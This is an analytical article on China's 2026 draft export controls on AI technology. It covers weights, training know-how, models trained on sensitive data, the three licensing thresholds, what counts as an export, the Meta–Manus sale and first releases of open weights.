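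China added algorithms in 2020, after the first Trump administration threatened to ban TikTok unless its Chinese owner, ByteDance, sold the app's American business to a US company, according to The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026). The new entry covered technology that uses data analysis to recommend personalised content. ByteDance could still sell TikTok's American offices and contracts, but it needed a licence to include the recommendation system, which was much of what a buyer wanted.

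That entry described a function and set no minimum size or performance, so in principle it covered a bookshop's recommendation engine as well as TikTok's. The 2026 entry on the core technology of large models applies only above certain thresholds. It requires a licence for the weights, key checkpoints (copies of the weights saved partway through training), source code, architecture design, and methods for improving training and for running the model faster.

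Controlling these parts separately closes a gap that a rule covering only weights would leave. Under such a rule, a company that could not send its weights to a foreign partner could still send the training code and advice on using it, and a partner with enough chips could train a similar model. Know-how is also most of what the leading Chinese companies have left to protect. They publish their weights, which also reveals the architecture, but ChinaTalk notes that they keep their training data, data-processing pipelines and training code private.

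On a plain reading, though, the entry covers a training method only as part of a model that passes one of the thresholds. A company could develop a method on a small model, send it abroad without a licence, and later use it at home to train a model with three trillion parameters. The company would need a licence to export the method only after training the larger model.

A buyer can also learn a good deal about a technology while negotiating for it, so existing Chinese rules require the exporter of a restricted technology to obtain a letter of intent before substantive talks begin, and then an export licence. The rules also treat technical services as technology exports, according to the Chinese law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal's *技术出口目录修订（上篇）* (2026), so paid advice could need a licence. A licence requirement seems much less likely to stop an engineer from taking tacit knowledge to a new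 job abroad.

### Models trained on sensitive data

Two other entries depend on a model's training data. The draft would ban the export of large models trained on China's "core data" and offered as services, and would require an export licence for those trained on "important data". China's cyberspace regulator defines important data broadly, as information whose leak may endanger national security, the economy, social stability or public safety. Core data is a more sensitive class.

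Jincheng Tongda & Neal point out that these entries can apply even if the data itself never leaves China. A company does not need a licence on this ground if important data makes up no more than 0.1% of the training data, the model does not reproduce it, the company takes the necessary security measures, and the data does not substantially improve research on core technologies in its field. If officials measure the share in tokens, the limit for a 20-trillion-token training set would be 20 billion tokens, more text than all of English Wikipedia. An inspector could not work out the share from the weights and would need the company's training records.

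The draft would also regulate by purpose, banning exports of high-performance AI agents meant specifically or mainly for critical infrastructure, defence or core government systems.

### Three tests, any of which is enough

The draft requires a licence for a large model's core technology if the model took at least 10^26 operations to train, has at least two trillion parameters, or ranks in the global top ten.

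The first threshold is the same as in Biden's order and California's SB 53. According to Epoch AI estimates cited by ChinaTalk, no Chinese model released by 20 October had reached it, and the largest training runs used about 2 × 10^25 operations. Four Chinese models had passed two trillion parameters: Kimi K3, ERNIE 5.0 and two versions of Qwen 3.8.

The two tests give such different results because Chinese companies, which are short of chips, often use a design called mixture of experts. It divides much of the network into many sections, known as "experts", and a small routing program activates only a few of them for each token.

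A model might have two trillion parameters, with 50 billion active for any one token, and be trained on 20 trillion tokens. By the usual formula, training would take 6 × (5 × 10^10) × (2 × 10^13), or 6 × 10^24, operations. The model would meet the parameter test, but its training compute would be only about a seventeenth of the threshold in the first test and would also fall below the EU's threshold, which is lower. At the chip price used earlier, the run would cost about $8.3 million. Reaching 10^26 operations would take about 333 trillion training tokens.

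A model with 100 billion parameters, all of them active, would take 1.2 × 10^25 operations to train on the same text. That is twice as many operations with a twentieth of the parameters, and the model would meet neither numerical test. These figures alone don't show which of the two models is more capable. ChinaTalk considers total parameters a much better measure of the Chinese frontier than compute, which seems right while chips are scarce in China.

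A developer can avoid the parameter test by building a model with 1.9 trillion parameters. It might also remove rarely used experts from a finished model before exporting it, which would probably reduce the model's quality. Staying under the threshold will become a greater disadvantage if the best models keep growing. In September Alibaba announced plans for models with five to ten trillion parameters.

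The methods described earlier, including better training recipes and distillation, let developers stay under the compute test's threshold of 10^26. A Chinese developer that uses them to save chips will stay under it without trying to.

The ranking test is the vaguest. It refers to public evaluations by "mainstream" testing organisations and large industrial platforms in China or abroad, without naming them. A model can qualify on its overall performance, specialised abilities, worldwide usage, safety, training efficiency or other measures. Leaderboards often disagree, so a company could cite one that ranks its model eleventh while an official cites another that ranks it ninth. Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026) explains that the test applies at the time of export, so a company could also wait for newer models to push its own down the list, or export the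 model before anyone has ranked it.

Unlike a fixed number, a relative test does not go out of date. Oddly, though, because safety is one of the measures, a model with modest capabilities could need an export licence for being one of the ten safest in the world.

### What counts as an export

The ministry published answers to questions about the draft on the same day, and ITHome's *商务部回应《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》拟增列人工智能等技术* (2026) reprints them. The main question for the ministry is whether restricted technology moves from inside China to outside. A Chinese company with a model that meets one of the three tests would therefore face different rules depending on how it reached foreign customers:

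| What the company does | Proposed treatment |
|---|---|
| Sells access through an app, a website or a programming interface | Not an export of the model |
| Puts a lightweight version on customers' own devices | Not an export of the model |
| Runs the model in its own data centre abroad | Export, but an automatic licence may be available |
| Gives a foreign customer the weights to run | Export that needs a licence |
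| Publishes the weights for the first time | Export, with an automatic licence |

The first row is nearly the opposite of the US order on Anthropic's hosted models. The ministry's approach is easier to apply because a company knows where its weights are, even if it doesn't know its customers' nationalities. But it doesn't cover distillation, because under these definitions a model's answers are not restricted technology.

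The weights can leave China even when customers receive only the model's answers. National Law Review advises companies to record what they actually transfer, because a contract for hosted access does not show that the weights stayed in China. The provider may have copied them to a server overseas. The ministry has not defined "lightweight" either, so it is unclear how far a company must shrink a large model before putting it on a laptop.

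### The sale of Manus

The interim registration rule covers selling a technology to someone abroad, licensing it for use abroad, and any other case the ministry specifies. It also applies when a foreign person or company becomes the owner or "actual controller" of Chinese technology, which closely fits the case of Manus.

Manus was a Beijing start-up that made an AI agent, a program that plans and carries out tasks with little supervision. It moved to Singapore in 2025, and that December Meta agreed to buy it for more than $2 billion. China's Commerce Ministry began examining whether the deal needed an export licence. In March 2026 the authorities summoned the chief executive, Xiao Hong, and the chief scientist, Ji Yichao, and barred both from leaving China, according to the Korean outlet OhmyNews' *중국, AI 모델·에이전트 기술 수출 제한한다*. A security review led by China's main economic planning agency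 then forced the companies to reverse the sale.

A control on weights would have done little here. Manus had built its agent largely on other companies' models, including Anthropic's Claude, so Meta was mostly buying the software around them and the people who knew how to improve it. The Chinese government kept that know-how in China with a travel ban, a far harsher measure than an export licence.

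The government could treat a similar sale as an export of technology if the final catalogue keeps the same triggers and the agent meets the draft's performance thresholds. Moving the head office to Singapore first would not prevent this, because the rule applies to the technology itself. The rule would be less useful against founders who left China before developing anything.

The announcement doesn't define "actual controller". Chinese company law uses the term for someone who can direct a company in practice, however many shares they own, but National Law Review notes that the ministries have not adopted that definition. The ministries also have not explained how the rule treats companies that foreign investors hold through contracts instead of shares, a common arrangement in Chinese technology. A minority investment that leaves control unchanged would not trigger registration by itself.

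### First releases of open weights

The draft exempts AI technology that is already public through open-source release or academic papers. It therefore does not cover the weights of Kimi K3 and DeepSeek's existing models, although it may cover the unpublished training code behind them. The exemption does not apply to a first release, because the weights are still secret when the company decides to publish them. The ministry would treat the release as an export but grant a licence automatically, so the company could in effect report the release and go ahead.

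Unlike the US control, the Chinese procedure would give officials notice before a company publishes its weights, which cannot be undone, and a legal basis for intervening if they later made the licence less automatic. Officials have not yet said who qualifies for the licence or how quickly they would respond to applications, and the licence has no safety test attached. As under the US rule, a company could find it easier to publish its weights than to send them to a single foreign customer.

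According to ChinaTalk, companies have an incentive to release new models before the rule becomes final, because anything public by then will be exempt. Registration has apparently not stopped releases so far. Within a week of the announcement, a social media account run by the state broadcaster reported that DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered and then completed open-source releases and overseas licensing, according to ITHome's *DeepSeek、MiniMax 已顺利履行登记手续，完成开源和海外授权使用*.

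Moonshot's next release is better evidence, because anyone can download it. By 21 November the company had published the full weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which People's Daily's *国产大模型引领全球开源生态 累计下载量突破100亿次* (2026) called the largest open model in the world by number of parameters. The model would almost certainly have met the two-trillion test. The article, in the Communist Party's newspaper, celebrated more than ten billion downloads of Chinese open models. A government planning to stop such releases soon would be unlikely to advertise them.

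### Safety, security or property

The ministry says the AI entries should keep the technology safe, controllable and under human control. Its main example is software that writes and alters malicious code by itself. Criminals or other hostile groups could use such software against power grids or government systems, and the draft would ban its export above certain thresholds. The draft would also require a licence to export AI that is very good at finding software vulnerabilities, since defenders also need such AI.

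These entries have a plausible safety purpose. The entry on large models looks more like protection of valuable property, and ChinaTalk classes it that way, along with the entries on chip design and computing clusters. Worldwide usage and training efficiency indicate a model's commercial value, not whether it can help someone build a weapon. The ministry also promises to remove technologies from the catalogue once they are no longer advanced. This makes more sense as a way to keep a lead over foreign rivals than as a safety policy, because an older model can be as dangerous as it was when it was new.

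A safety rule would also have to deal with what happens inside China. The draft does not require companies to test their models, and it puts no limits on training them, using them internally or supplying them to Chinese customers. A foreign attacker could still rent a restricted model through its programming interface. By contrast, one of the biomedical entries would ban the export of certain methods for making pathogens more dangerous, without the exceptions the draft gives to drug companies, so the ministries are evidently able to write strict controls on dangerous knowledge.

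Chinese commentary is fairly open about the economic motive. Global Times' *China's dynamic adjustments to its tech export management* describes the catalogue as a way to safeguard the country's "economic and technological rights and interests". It complains that American investment rules have led some US funds to make Chinese companies relocate, and cites an AI video company that closed its Shenzhen business and moved its whole team to the United States. In Hong Kong, HK01's *中國禁止出口限制升級針對了誰？* (2026) welcomes the list as a source of bargaining power against American chip controls. The ministry calls the revision routine and says it is not aimed at any country.

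Chinese leaders may not see these as separate purposes. Xi Jinping told a study session in 2020 that protecting intellectual property bears on national security because it safeguards the country's core technologies. An official who could refuse a licence to send a company's weights to a foreign rival could also refuse one to send them to a criminal group. But without published criteria for refusal, nobody outside the ministry can tell how much safety would affect its decisions.

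The comment period ended on 15 November. The ministry says it consulted the main companies before publishing the draft. By early December it had released neither the comments nor a final catalogue. On 1 December, Yulchon's *China Moves To Expand Export Controls* (2026) reported that the final scope had not been determined, and two days later Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies* (2026) still called the amendments a proposal. Until the ministries finish, companies must decide for themselves whether their technology is on the list. The registration form also covers exports made without a contract, which ChinaTalk thinks may refer to open-source releases and to code a company shares with its own foreign offices.
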